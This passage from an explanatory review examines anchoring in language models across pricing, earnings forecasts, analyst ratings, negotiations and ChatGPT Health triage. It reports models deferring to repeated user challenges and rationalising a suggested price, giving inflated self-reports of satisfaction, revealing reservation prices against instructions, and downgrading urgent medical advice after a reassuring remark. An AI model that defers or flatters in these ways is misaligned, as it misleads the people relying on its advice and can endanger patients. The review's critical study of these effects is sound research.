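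These results also cover only the models that responded to suggestions. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it because its answers were unreliable. It showed little or no systematic response to the suggested price.

### The same suggestion after an answer

In a second experiment, Cohen and Hage-Youssef let each model recommend a price first. They then asked the model whether it was sure and gave the suggested price and its source. If the model did not adopt that price, they repeated the suggestion up to four more times, more assertively each time. The table shows how often the models recommended exactly the suggested price.

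| Suggested price | Claude, suggestion in the first prompt | Claude, after one challenge | Claude, after up to five | GPT, suggestion in the first prompt | GPT, after one challenge | GPT, after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | 23.2% | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
| $78 / $70 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 7.0% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| $100 / $90 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
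| $160 | 0% | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Counting only exact matches understates how much GPT responded to suggestions in the first prompt. When the suggestion was $70, GPT's price matched it exactly in only 7.0 percent of runs but was within two dollars of it in 85.2 percent.

Claude's change is hard to explain as a sound use of information. The brief, the suggested price and the source were the same in both experiments, so someone who weighs evidence consistently should reach the same price in either order. The challenge also nearly erased the difference between sources. Claude adopted the $52 suggestion in 99.0 percent of conversations when it came from an intern and 100 percent when it came from McKinsey.

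This extra movement looks more like deference to the user than anchoring, because the user is now questioning the model's answer. A user's doubt could carry some information, but repeating the same suggestion more forcefully adds none. Cohen and Hage-Youssef sometimes attribute the effect to simply asking "Are you sure?", but every challenge also restated a price. Asking the question without a price would show how much the doubt contributed.

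When challenged with a suggested price of $100 or $160, Claude usually either adopted it exactly or stayed within two dollars of its original price. Few answers fell in between, a pattern that averages would have hidden. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive price for a new brand. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and argued that the fabric, certification and European production placed the shirt in the luxury range. A manager who read only the second answer would not know that the figure came from an intern.

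### Earnings forecasts and the analysts' consensus

In earnings forecasting, a model can be given a suggested number, and the true number is known a few months later. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied 13 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models read management's discussion of results in US companies' quarterly filings and forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. The prompt also included the consensus, which is the average of professional analysts' forecasts made before the filing.

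Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using the consensus:

- In the direct format, the prompt described the consensus as an anchor for expectations and told the model to depart from it when the filing supported a revision. The model then gave its own forecast.
- In the consensus-anchored format, the model gave only an adjustment between −3 and +3, which the researchers added to the consensus. The prompt told it to keep the adjustment close to zero unless the filing contained strong evidence.

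The second format raised the share of model forecasts within the analysts' range (lowest to highest individual forecast) from 41.1 to 59.5 percent. It also increased the average error against reported earnings. The models had the consensus in both formats, so this result does not show how adding an anchor affects a model's forecasts.

Part of the first change results from the format. The average of the analysts' forecasts always lies inside their range, so a model that always answered zero, leaving the consensus unadjusted, would score 100 percent. More surprisingly, about 40 percent of the anchored forecasts still fell outside the range because the model had adjusted the consensus too much. The larger errors may therefore come from poor adjustments rather than from giving the consensus too much weight.

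The increase in error is puzzlingly large. Wang and colleagues report 10.798 without stating a unit, but the measure is the difference between forecast and reported earnings per share, so the unit should be dollars. Adjustments are limited to 3 dollars, so the consensus itself would have to be wrong by at least 7.80 dollars per share on average, more than most companies earn per share in a quarter. A few extreme companies, records in the wrong units or adjustments outside the permitted limits could produce such a figure.

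Comparisons with individual analysts are less sensitive to extreme cases than the average error is. The anchored format did not reliably change how often the models beat the median analyst (a difference of 1.2 percentage points), but they beat the best analyst less often, by 7.4 percentage points. These results give no evidence that the format made the models more accurate, but they suggest a smaller loss of accuracy than the average error does.

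A forecast within the range of expert forecasts can be less accurate than one outside it. Suppose that three analysts forecast earnings of $1.00, $1.05 and $1.10 per share, and the company then reports $1.40. A model's forecast of $1.06 would be within the analysts' range but wrong by 34 cents, whereas $1.30 would be wrong by only 10. Being within the range is a good sign only when the analysts are accurate. If they have all missed the same development, a model's forecast that stays close to theirs will also fail to reflect it.

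In another task, Wang and colleagues had models score companies by their expected stock returns after a filing, using prompts with and without analysts' expectations. Adding the expectations to the filing text left the average correlation between the scores and the actual returns almost unchanged (a difference of −0.0003 on the first trading day). Adding the company's financial rankings raised it by 0.0089. Investors had probably already taken analysts' expectations into account, which may therefore have contained little new information about returns.

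A model may also have learned the outcomes in old market data during training. Wang and colleagues checked this for returns by hiding company names and dates from Qwen3-32B. Its first-day correlation fell only from 0.076 to 0.072, so it was not relying mainly on recognising the companies.

A higher consensus should sometimes lower a forecast. Earnings of $2.00 per share are good news if analysts expected $1.70 and bad news if they expected $2.30. Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, tested this with invented announcements, changing the consensus while keeping the reported earnings fixed. Qwen2.5-7B raised its score for a positive return by 87 percentage points when earnings beat the consensus. The change was 7 points for Phi-3.5-mini and almost nothing for four smaller models.

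In five of the six models, upbeat or gloomy commentary that contained no facts moved the forecast more than the gap between earnings and consensus did. The four smallest models were also poor at judging whether earnings had beaten the consensus, so their lack of response to the gap probably reflects poor comprehension rather than resistance to an anchor.

### Real and fake analyst ratings

Analysts also publish opinions on whether a stock will do well. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), Hu and Zhao collected 8,868 analyst reports whose first sentence rated the company as bullish (likely to do well), neutral or bearish. They gave models each report in three versions: with the original rating, with that sentence removed, and with a different, fake rating. The models then gave their own ratings. The table shows how often the models' ratings matched the analyst's rating or the fake one.

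| Model | Matches analyst, rating removed | Matches analyst, rating shown | Matches fake rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

Most of this agreement, which Hu and Zhao call the "herding score", is not herding. GPT-5.1 agreed with the analyst on 87.4 percent of reports without seeing the rating, because the rest of the report supports the same conclusion and most ratings are bullish. Showing the rating raised agreement by only 7.2 percentage points.

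The fake ratings are a better test because they always differ from the analyst's, so a model can match one only by disagreeing with the analyst. Without any rating, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6 percent of reports, so it would have matched the fake rating at most that often. When shown the fake rating, it matched it on 33.5 percent, so the fake rating changed its answer on at least 21 percent of reports. The same calculation gives at least 38 percent for GPT-4.1 and 39 percent for Mistral-7B. Gemma-7B shows no sign of an effect. Hu and Zhao report that models matched the fake rating about 30 percent of the time on average, but the figures in their table average 38 percent.

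A model has less excuse for following the fake rating than for following a colleague's wrong diagnosis, because it can read the analyst's full argument, which contradicts the rating. But the rating is presented as an expert's, so it deserves some weight if such ratings are usually right.

Hu and Zhao checked this against later stock returns, which they used to classify about 30 percent of the stocks as bullish, 40 percent as neutral and 30 percent as bearish. The analysts' ratings were correct 33.1 percent of the time. Analysts had rated 72 percent of the stocks bullish and only 26 of the 8,868 bearish. Someone who handed out the same mix of ratings at random would have been right about 32.7 percent of the time, so the ratings contained almost no information about these returns. (They may do better over a different period.)

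The models should therefore have given the rating almost no weight in this task, but following it barely reduced their accuracy, because they were no better at predicting returns themselves. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 33.0 percent with the original rating and 33.6 percent without it. Some smaller models fell to about 27 percent without the rating, which Hu and Zhao interpret as a sign that these models had depended on the analyst. But a model that always answered "neutral" would have scored 40 percent, more than any of the models or the analysts. Even after Hu and Zhao removed other strongly opinionated sentences from the reports, the best model reached only 37.7 percent. The fake ratings clearly changed the models' answers, but we cannot conclude from the returns that independent judgment would have led to better investments.

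### Listing prices and homes

No published experiment appears to have varied a home's listing price and measured the effect on a model's valuation. The closest is *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), which simulates a negotiation in which a seller quotes an asking price for an apartment. The buyer's goal there is to get a low price rather than to estimate the apartment's value accurately.

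*On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately three models price homes in King County (the area around Seattle), Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. The study varied the price information in the prompt but did not test listing prices as anchors. The models were generally most accurate when the prompt included ten comparable homes with their prices, and least accurate when it described only the home being priced. With ten nearby sales and a market report, GPT-4o-mini had an average error of 13.9 percent in King County, about the same as a conventional statistical model trained on nearly 13,000 local sales. Prices in a prompt can therefore move an estimate closer to the actual price.

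The models were also overconfident. Geerts and colleagues asked them for price ranges that would contain the true price 90 percent of the time, but the ranges contained it only 1.2 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the model and the location. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026) cites these weaknesses and suggests using language models to extract details from property listings rather than to value the property.

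Overconfidence could make a model follow a listing price too little. In King County, GPT-4o-mini's ranges were about $98,000 wide on average, which implies a standard deviation of roughly $30,000 if errors follow a bell curve. But only 35.5 percent of the ranges contained the true price, which suggests that the real standard deviation was above $100,000. Suppose that a listing price has a standard deviation of $60,000 as a signal of value. A model that trusted its own range would give the listing price a weight of

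30,000² / (30,000² + 60,000²) = 0.2

If the model's own estimate has a more realistic standard deviation of $100,000, the weight should be about 0.74. Whether models use their stated uncertainty in this way is unknown. If they do, a low anchoring index for home valuations could be a sign of overconfidence.

Sales records that include the original listing price would allow a direct test of anchoring. A researcher could ask a model to value each home with no listing price, with the real one, and with one raised or lowered by 10 percent. The prompt could attribute the same figure to the seller in some runs and to a random-number generator in others. The researcher would have to compare the valuations with final sale prices. Geerts and colleagues' Barcelona data would not work because they contain asking prices instead, so a model that copied the listing price would appear perfectly accurate.

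Past sales could also supply the benchmark that the T-shirt experiment lacked. A researcher could use them to find which weighted combination of the model's own estimate and the real listing price best predicted the sale price. If the best combination gave the listing price a weight of 0.7, a model with an index of 0.4 would be giving it too little weight.

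## First offers: simulated negotiations

Unlike the pricing models in the previous section, a model in a negotiation faces an opponent, who suggests a figure and profits if the model moves toward it. Researchers study this by having two language models bargain as seller and buyer. Each has a private *reservation price*, the worst price it would accept. They take turns making offers until one accepts, one walks away or the turns run out.

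Suppose the seller's reservation price is $40 and the buyer's is $60. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the $20 difference is the *surplus* they divide. At a price of $55, the seller gets $15 of it and the buyer $5.

Like a listing price, a first offer can be an informative anchor. A high opening offer may mean that the seller's minimum price is high, in which case a buyer who holds out for a low price risks losing the deal. Opening first can be an advantage even when both negotiators are perfectly rational.

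### Rubinstein's benchmark

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of alternating offers in 1982. In the model, two sides divide a fixed sum, each knows everything about the other, and both value a payoff less the later it arrives. Patience is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when delayed by one round. A negotiator with a patience of 0.9 values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now.

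Call the first mover's patience d1 and the other side's d2. Let x be the share the first mover keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share the other side would keep if it made the offer instead. By refusing and waiting a round, the other side could get y, which is worth d2 × y now. The first mover must offer at least that much and has no reason to offer more, so 1 − x = d2 × y. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives 1 − y = d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives the first mover's share:

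x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

If both sides have a patience of 0.9, the first mover gets 0.1/0.19, or about 52.6 percent. This share falls as both sides become more patient, reaching 50.3 percent when both have a patience of 0.99. Differences in patience matter much more than who moves first. A first mover with a patience of 0.4 gets only 15.6 percent against an opponent with 0.9.

In Rubinstein's model, the advantage comes from making the offer. Asking for more than x gains nothing, because the other side refuses. The model therefore does not explain any experimental finding that a higher opening offer raises the final price.

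### Splitting the difference

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) reported an early result from NegotiationArena, their platform for bargaining games between models. GPT-4 played both sides of 100 sales. The program drew the seller's cost at random from 20 to 40 and the buyer's willingness to pay from 60 to 80, and the seller always made the first offer. The rank correlation between first and final price was 0.716, where 1 means that both prices rank the games in the same order. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that the first offer was a strong anchor.

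They also found that both sides tended to split the difference, making each new offer close to the average of the seller's and buyer's last offers. This habit alone turns a higher opening offer into a higher price. In the example below, the buyer answers either opening with $40, and each side then proposes the midpoint of the last two offers.

| Offer | Seller opens at $70 | Seller opens at $100 |
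|---|---|---|
| Buyer's counteroffer | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| Seller's second offer | $55.00 | $70.00 |
| Buyer's second offer | $47.50 | $55.00 |
| Seller's third offer | $51.25 | $62.50 |
| Buyer's third offer | $49.38 | $58.75 |
| Price the offers approach | $50.00 | $60.00 |

The offers approach one third of the opening plus two thirds of the counteroffer. Raising the opening by $30 therefore raises the price by $10, an anchoring index of 0.33. If the buyer accepts the seller's second offer instead of continuing, the index is 0.5. The price can rise this way without any change in the buyer's view of what the object is worth or how low the seller would go. The buyer could offset the higher opening with a lower counteroffer. If the buyer answers $100 with $25, the offers approach $50 again.

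People often split the difference, and doing so often closes a deal, but GPT-4 also did it where it made no sense. Bianchi and colleagues gave some buyers a willingness to pay about ten times the seller's cost. These buyers offered more than the seller's first price in 41 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for ordinary buyers. Offering more than the asking price is a mistake whatever that price reveals about the seller. They suspect that GPT-4 treated meeting in the middle as a requirement. If so, the willingness to pay in the buyer's own instructions pulled its offer upward.

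### Sellers with instructions to anchor

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, by Takenami and three colleagues at Kyoto University, compares sellers that were told to anchor with sellers that were not. The models bargained over 161 items from Craigslist, including a stool and an apartment. Each pair negotiated every item twice, for 322 negotiations per condition. The buyer's target price was lower than the seller's.

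In the baseline condition, neither side received advice about anchoring. In the second condition, the seller's prompt described the anchoring effect and told the seller to open above its target. In the third, the buyer's prompt also warned it about this tactic and suggested that it keep its own target in mind, make a low counteroffer and ask the seller to justify the price.

The researchers scored each price with a utility formula. The table shows their average scores converted to a simpler scale, where 0 percent is the buyer's target and 100 percent is the seller's.

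| Model on both sides | Baseline | Seller told to anchor | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

The instruction raised the average price by 26 to 44 points, and the warning lowered it by only 4 to 14 points. All these differences were statistically significant.

However, they may overstate the effect of the opening itself, because the instruction could change everything the seller did. In one pair of apartment negotiations, the seller opened at $2,550 in the baseline and at $2,750 after the instruction, and the final prices were $2,150 and $2,450. The final price rose by $300 when the opening rose by only $200, which gives an anchoring index of 1.5. The buyer made the same counteroffers in both, $1,530 and then $1,900, but the seller came down by $250 in its second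 offer in the baseline and by only $100 after the instruction. One pair of conversations proves little, but these results suggest that the seller had also become tougher.

The buyers were easy to move, too. Their prompt gave them a target but no upper limit, and let them pay more for a really good item. The researchers worded it this way to keep negotiations from breaking down. Buyers with a firm budget might have moved less.

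After each deal, the buyer and seller answered a 16-question satisfaction survey designed for human negotiators, on a scale from 1 to 7. In three of the four models, sellers reported higher satisfaction when they anchored. Buyers paid far more when the seller anchored, but their reported satisfaction hardly changed. GPT-4o buyers rated the process slightly higher, at 5.42 compared with 5.30 without anchoring. Takenami and colleagues suggest that a buyer treats a reduction from an inflated opening offer as a success, as people sometimes do.

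The ratings also depend on how the survey is given. When the researchers gave the models finished transcripts and repeated the survey, GPT-4o sellers' ratings of their own conduct and competence rose from 5.21 to 6.22 in the baseline. A model's favorable report on a purchase it negotiated is therefore not reliable evidence of a good price.

The results for reasoning models are mixed, and only one model, QwQ, supports the claim that reasoning protects an unwarned buyer. When a GPT-4o seller was instructed to anchor, the price rose by 27 points for a GPT-4o buyer and by 28 for the reasoning model o1. Warning the buyer reduced these rises to 22 and 14 points respectively. The o1 buyer paid less than GPT-4o in every condition, including the baseline, but without a warning it was no less susceptible to anchoring. For QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, the price rose by 18 points without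 a warning, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5. With the warning, QwQ's price did not rise at all.

Takenami and colleagues also gave each agent a random personality, using adjectives such as "very timid" or "a bit sophisticated" for the five traits psychologists most often measure. None of the traits predicted how much the buyer lost to anchoring (correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.10). This makes a strong link unlikely, at least for personalities defined by a few words in a prompt.

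### Why correlations can mislead

In NegotiationArena, the seller's random cost could have produced the correlation of 0.716 without any anchoring. Suppose every seller opens at twice its cost and accepts no less than $10 above cost, and every buyer holds out until the seller reaches that minimum. Sellers with costs of $20, $30 and $40 will open at $40, $60 and $80 and sell at $30, $40 and $50. The rank correlation between opening and sale prices is 1, even though the opening prices did not influence any buyer.

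A much larger study shows how much a private value can distort such figures. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated a buyer ordering goods from a supplier, a task for which Walmart already uses AI agents. The two sides had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated against a copy of themselves. The buyer made the first offer in 1,080 negotiations and the seller in another 1,080. The table shows the correlations between opening and final terms.

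| Negotiations | Quantity, buyer opens | Payment, buyer opens | Quantity, seller opens | Payment, seller opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.911 | 0.862 | 0.164 | 0.381 |
| High demand only | 0.349 | 0.687 | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Low demand only | 0.310 | 0.628 | 0.269 | 0.478 |

Most of the 0.911 correlation on quantity comes from the buyer's private knowledge of demand, so it overstates the strength of anchoring. Buyers with high demand opened at 77.8 units on average and those with low demand at 41.6, and each group had good reason to end near its own opening figure. Among buyers with the same demand, the correlation is only 0.31 to 0.35.

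When the seller opens, combining the two groups has the opposite effect and hides part of the relationship within each group. The seller, who doesn't know the demand, opened at 60.5 units on average. The quantity then tends to rise for one kind of buyer and fall for the other.

Payments still correlated more strongly with the opening offer than quantities did, at 0.48 to 0.73 within each group. Liang and Xu interpret this as anchoring, but it could have other causes. They told both agents how patient each side was, and a patient buyer can both open low and settle low. Larger orders also cost more. Outcomes also varied by model, with buyers keeping an average of 70 percent of the surplus when Alibaba's Qwen models played themselves and 40 percent when OpenAI's models did. Calculating the correlations separately for each combination of model, demand, patience and order of play would remove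 these influences. Liang and Xu ran each combination 15 times.

Making the first offer had little effect on how the surplus was divided. Buyers received 54.1 percent of it when they opened and 52.8 percent when the seller did. If both sides had known the demand, Rubinstein's formula would predict an average gap of about 8 percentage points across the study's four patience settings.

The models also responded less to patience than the theory predicts. Under Liang and Xu's benchmark, which allows for the private information, a buyer with a patience of 0.4 facing a seller with 0.9 should have received about 13 percent of the surplus, but it received 40.2 percent. With the values reversed, the buyer should have received about 91 percent but received 70.9 percent. Splitting the difference would move the shares closer to equal in this way.

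Aggressive first offers seemed to help when models from different companies negotiated with each other. Gemini 3 Pro typically claimed 82 to 92 percent of the surplus in its first offer. Against the other companies' best models, it obtained 66.7 percent as a buyer and 47.9 percent as a seller, while Qwen3-Max obtained only 27.3 percent as a seller. But Gemini 3 Pro also conceded differently in later rounds, so its first offers may explain only part of its success.

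### Experiments that set the opening

To isolate the effect of the first offer, the experimenter has to choose it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of this kind, a negotiation over the price of a camera. The seller opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another, and in a third the buyer made the first offer. The table shows the average final price and the anchoring index for the two seller openings.

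| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Anchoring index | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | 0.42 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | 0.49 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | 0.18 | $485.60 |

All three buyers paid more after the higher opening. The two larger effects lie within the range of 0.33 to 0.5 that splitting the difference alone would produce. Opening first helped two of the buyers and hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash. These results are the most direct evidence that the opening price matters, but they cover one product and three outdated models from the same company. The prices also lack margins of error, so the $5.40 difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash could be noise.

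The camera test was a small part of a project to improve bargaining through feedback. Oh and colleagues score a buyer partly on the surplus it keeps, partly on whether it gets the product it wanted, and partly on what they call negotiation power:

(seller's opening price − final price) / (seller's opening price − seller's cost)

A buyer scores higher on this last measure when the seller's opening is inflated, even if the buyer ends up no better off. If the seller's cost is $400 and the buyer pays $450, the score is 0.58 after an opening of $520 and 0.67 after one of $550. Oh and colleagues chose the weights for the three parts to match people's judgments of which negotiations had gone better. The combined score predicted these judgments better than profit alone did, perhaps because people also give credit for bringing a price down.

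Feedback based on the score improved the buyers' reasoning in one way. They estimated the seller's cost from its concessions and worked out what a given price would be worth, rather than planning only to feign disinterest. The cost estimate gave them a reference point other than the opening offer. Oh and colleagues did not repeat the $550 and $520 comparison with these buyers, so whether the feedback reduced anchoring is unknown.

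When the opponent is another model, it is hard to tell which side caused a change in the final price, even if the opening offer is controlled. If the price rises, the buyer may have conceded too much, or the seller may have conceded less after starting higher. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the opponent with a program whose reservation price, urgency and concession rules are known to the researchers. Each of the 13 models tested took part in the same 1,800 negotiations. The strongest models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much surplus they kept.

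Because Zhang and colleagues know the program's rules, they can also calculate the best strategy against it. This gives them a benchmark, which the other studies lack, for how far an opening *should* move the buyer. A researcher could raise the program's opening, keep its later rules the same and compare the change in the model's counteroffer with the change in the best counteroffer. Separately asking the model to estimate the lowest price the seller would accept would show whether the opening had changed that estimate or only the counteroffer.

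### Human negotiators in the same games

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate a house sale that people had negotiated in an earlier experiment. Everyone saw an asking price of $240,000. The buyer privately valued the house at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000. People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint of the two valuations. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain, while o4-mini settled at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

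Shah and colleagues report that the models "anchor" at the edge of the possible range, but their anchor is not simply a first offer. They fit a curve to each side's offers,

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(a × x − c)

and call d the anchor. The tanh function runs from −1 to 1, so d is the middle of the range over which the offers move. A buyer who starts near $220,000 and ends near $230,000 would have an anchor of about $225,000. This explains an otherwise strange result, that the typical anchor for human buyers ($230,500) was higher than the one for human sellers ($229,500).

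The experiment therefore doesn't show whether models respond more strongly than people to an opening offer. The asking price was the same throughout, and the models settled further from it than people did. A simpler explanation for their low prices is that three of the four models, when playing the seller, often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. Once the seller has revealed that it will take $225,000, the buyer has little reason to offer more.

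In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people and language models played the same trading game. The models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while people made concessions for the sake of fairness. A model that readily accepts offers would benefit whoever opens ambitiously, even if the opening offer did not change its estimate of the goods' value.

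### Learning to open aggressively

A model can also learn to use extreme openings without any instruction to do so. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, on 802 Amazon products. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. Where a deal was possible, the reward was the buyer's share of the surplus:

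(buyer's budget − final price) / (buyer's budget − seller's cost)

A negotiation without a deal earned 0, and an offer above the budget earned −1.

Before training, the buyer's first offers were close to its budget. In the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to start much lower. By about round 20, its first offers were so low that many sellers refused to deal, and the reward stopped rising. The buyer then made less extreme first offers and reached more deals. From about round 30 it lowered them again, but this time it kept the negotiation going for longer and still closed about 90 percent of possible deals.

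One test product was a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer had a budget of $56, and the seller had a cost of $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and went up to its full $56 on its next turn. The trained buyer opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought the cologne at that price. It kept $26 of the $32.76 surplus between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget, or 79 percent.

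Across 128 test products, the trained buyer kept 84 percent of the surplus in the deals it made, compared with 24 percent before training and 44 percent for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It reached a deal in 92 percent of negotiations, about the same as GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer reached a deal in only 75 percent of negotiations, compared with 91 percent for a GPT-5.4 buyer. Liu and colleagues report 0.408 as both the trained buyer's share of the surplus per deal and its average reward, but the two cannot be equal when it earned nothing in a quarter of the negotiations. Even if 0.408 is only the share per deal, the average reward would be about 0.31, still well above the GPT-5.4 buyer's.

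Training changed the buyer's openings, concessions and arguments together, so its success does not show that its low openings worked as anchors. The deadlock around round 20 also shows that low openings alone could backfire. One could measure the effect of the opening by replacing the trained buyer's first offer with $10, $30 or $50 and letting the buyer continue from there.

This training also changes how much a seller can learn from an opening offer. The untrained buyer's $50 offer was a good clue to its $56 budget. If buyers learn to open at $10 whatever their budget, the seller can learn almost nothing about the budget from the offer. A seller who still moves toward $10 makes the same kind of error as the lawyers who were influenced by the dice.

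## Tests of released products and of systems that search or retrieve

The experiments so far mostly sent prompts directly to a model, with the anchor already in the text. A released product adds instructions and software around the model, which the company can change at any time. Some systems also look up past records or documents before answering, so the anchor may be in what they retrieve.

### ChatGPT Health and the reassuring friend

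OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. From 9 to 11 January, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested it through the ordinary website. They published the results in Nature Medicine as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions in 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses, each in a new conversation. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours,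 or going to the emergency department.

Three physicians had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. They chose a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline. For a patient with a suspected blood clot in the leg, for example, they accepted either seeing a doctor within 48 hours or going straight to the emergency department.

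| Vignettes | What the researchers counted | No remark | Remark | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | Advice that differed from the baseline answer | 8 of 240 (3.3%) | 32 of 240 (13.3%) | 11.69 (3.74 to 36.57) |
| Clear and urgent | Advice that was not urgent enough | 20 of 112 (17.9%) | 15 of 112 (13.4%) | 0.31 (0.07 to 1.30) |

Only the first result was statistically significant. Race, gender and trouble getting care had no significant effect on either outcome.

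The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The raw counts for the borderline cases give an odds ratio of

(32/208) / (8/232) ≈ 4.5

The published 11.7 comes from a regression that gives each case its own tendency to shift, so it estimates how much the remark multiplies the odds within a single case. If cases differ greatly, this ratio is larger than the one from the pooled counts. Suppose that the advice never changes in 81.5 percent of cases. In the other 18.5 percent, it changes 18 percent of the time without the remark and 72 percent of the time with it. The overall rates are then 3.3 and 13.3 percent, as in the study, but the odds ratio within the changeable cases is

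(0.72/0.28) / (0.18/0.82) ≈ 11.7

The raw rate of shifts was four times as high, so neither ratio means that a shift was 12 times as likely. A briefing on the website datadrivenmed mistakenly describes the chatbot as "nearly 12 times more likely" to shift toward less urgent care.

The briefing also overstates what the study found about direction. According to the published peer-review file of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care. The file does not divide these by whether there was a remark. But only 8 shifts occurred without one, so at least 11 of the 32 shifts after a remark must have been toward *more* urgent care. The remark made the advice less stable, but these totals do not show that it moved the advice toward reassurance. (One reviewer's summary mentions false alarm as well as false reassurance.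 If some remarks were alarming, shifts toward more urgent care could be anchoring too, but the abstract describes only remarks that played symptoms down.)

The shifts were also rarely dangerous by the physicians' standard. Only 3 of the 480 responses to borderline cases were less urgent than the lowest acceptable level. Moving from one acceptable answer to another is not clearly an error, and a friend who has seen the patient may know something useful.

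Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the remark had little effect in clear cases, but they measured clear and borderline cases differently. They counted any change of advice in borderline cases, but only insufficiently urgent advice in clear ones. Counting changes of advice in both groups would be fairer. The figure for clear cases also had little room to change, because 28 of the 35 failures came from a single asthma scenario, in which the chatbot gave insufficiently urgent advice in 28 of 32 responses.

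The study's best-known figure is that the chatbot gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 responses about two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), and does not measure anchoring. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, all 128 responses were correct.

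### Criticism, reply and retest

One reviewer objected that nobody had checked whether the tidy vignettes resembled real patients' messages. Another criticised the requirement to answer with a single letter, and said the 960 responses were a weaker test than they seemed because most of the variations hardly changed the answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that complete, well-organised information was a best case, so performance with real patients was unlikely to be better.

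OpenAI made a similar objection to the method. Its spokesperson told Medical Economics that the chatbot was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI has also said the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the physician Ranji regards performance in real triage as the decisive test. Follow-up questions could reduce anchoring by uncovering facts that outweigh a friend's opinion, but they could also increase it by giving the patient more chances to repeat that opinion.

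No one appears to have repeated the full test on ChatGPT Health. The closest retest is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers could not use the product in Australia, so they tested general models. They gave two models the original prompts for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, using the versions without test results. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency department.

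| Model | Asthma, no remark | Asthma, remark | Ketoacidosis, no remark | Ketoacidosis, remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The original study classed both cases as clear emergencies, so the results for Claude Opus 4.6 are evidence that anchoring can affect even clear cases. The drop from 8 to 1 is too large to attribute to chance, although it comes from a single case. ChatGPT Health had sent the same ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in all 16 conditions. The remark's effect therefore seems to depend on the model, and a result for one product is a poor guide to results for another.

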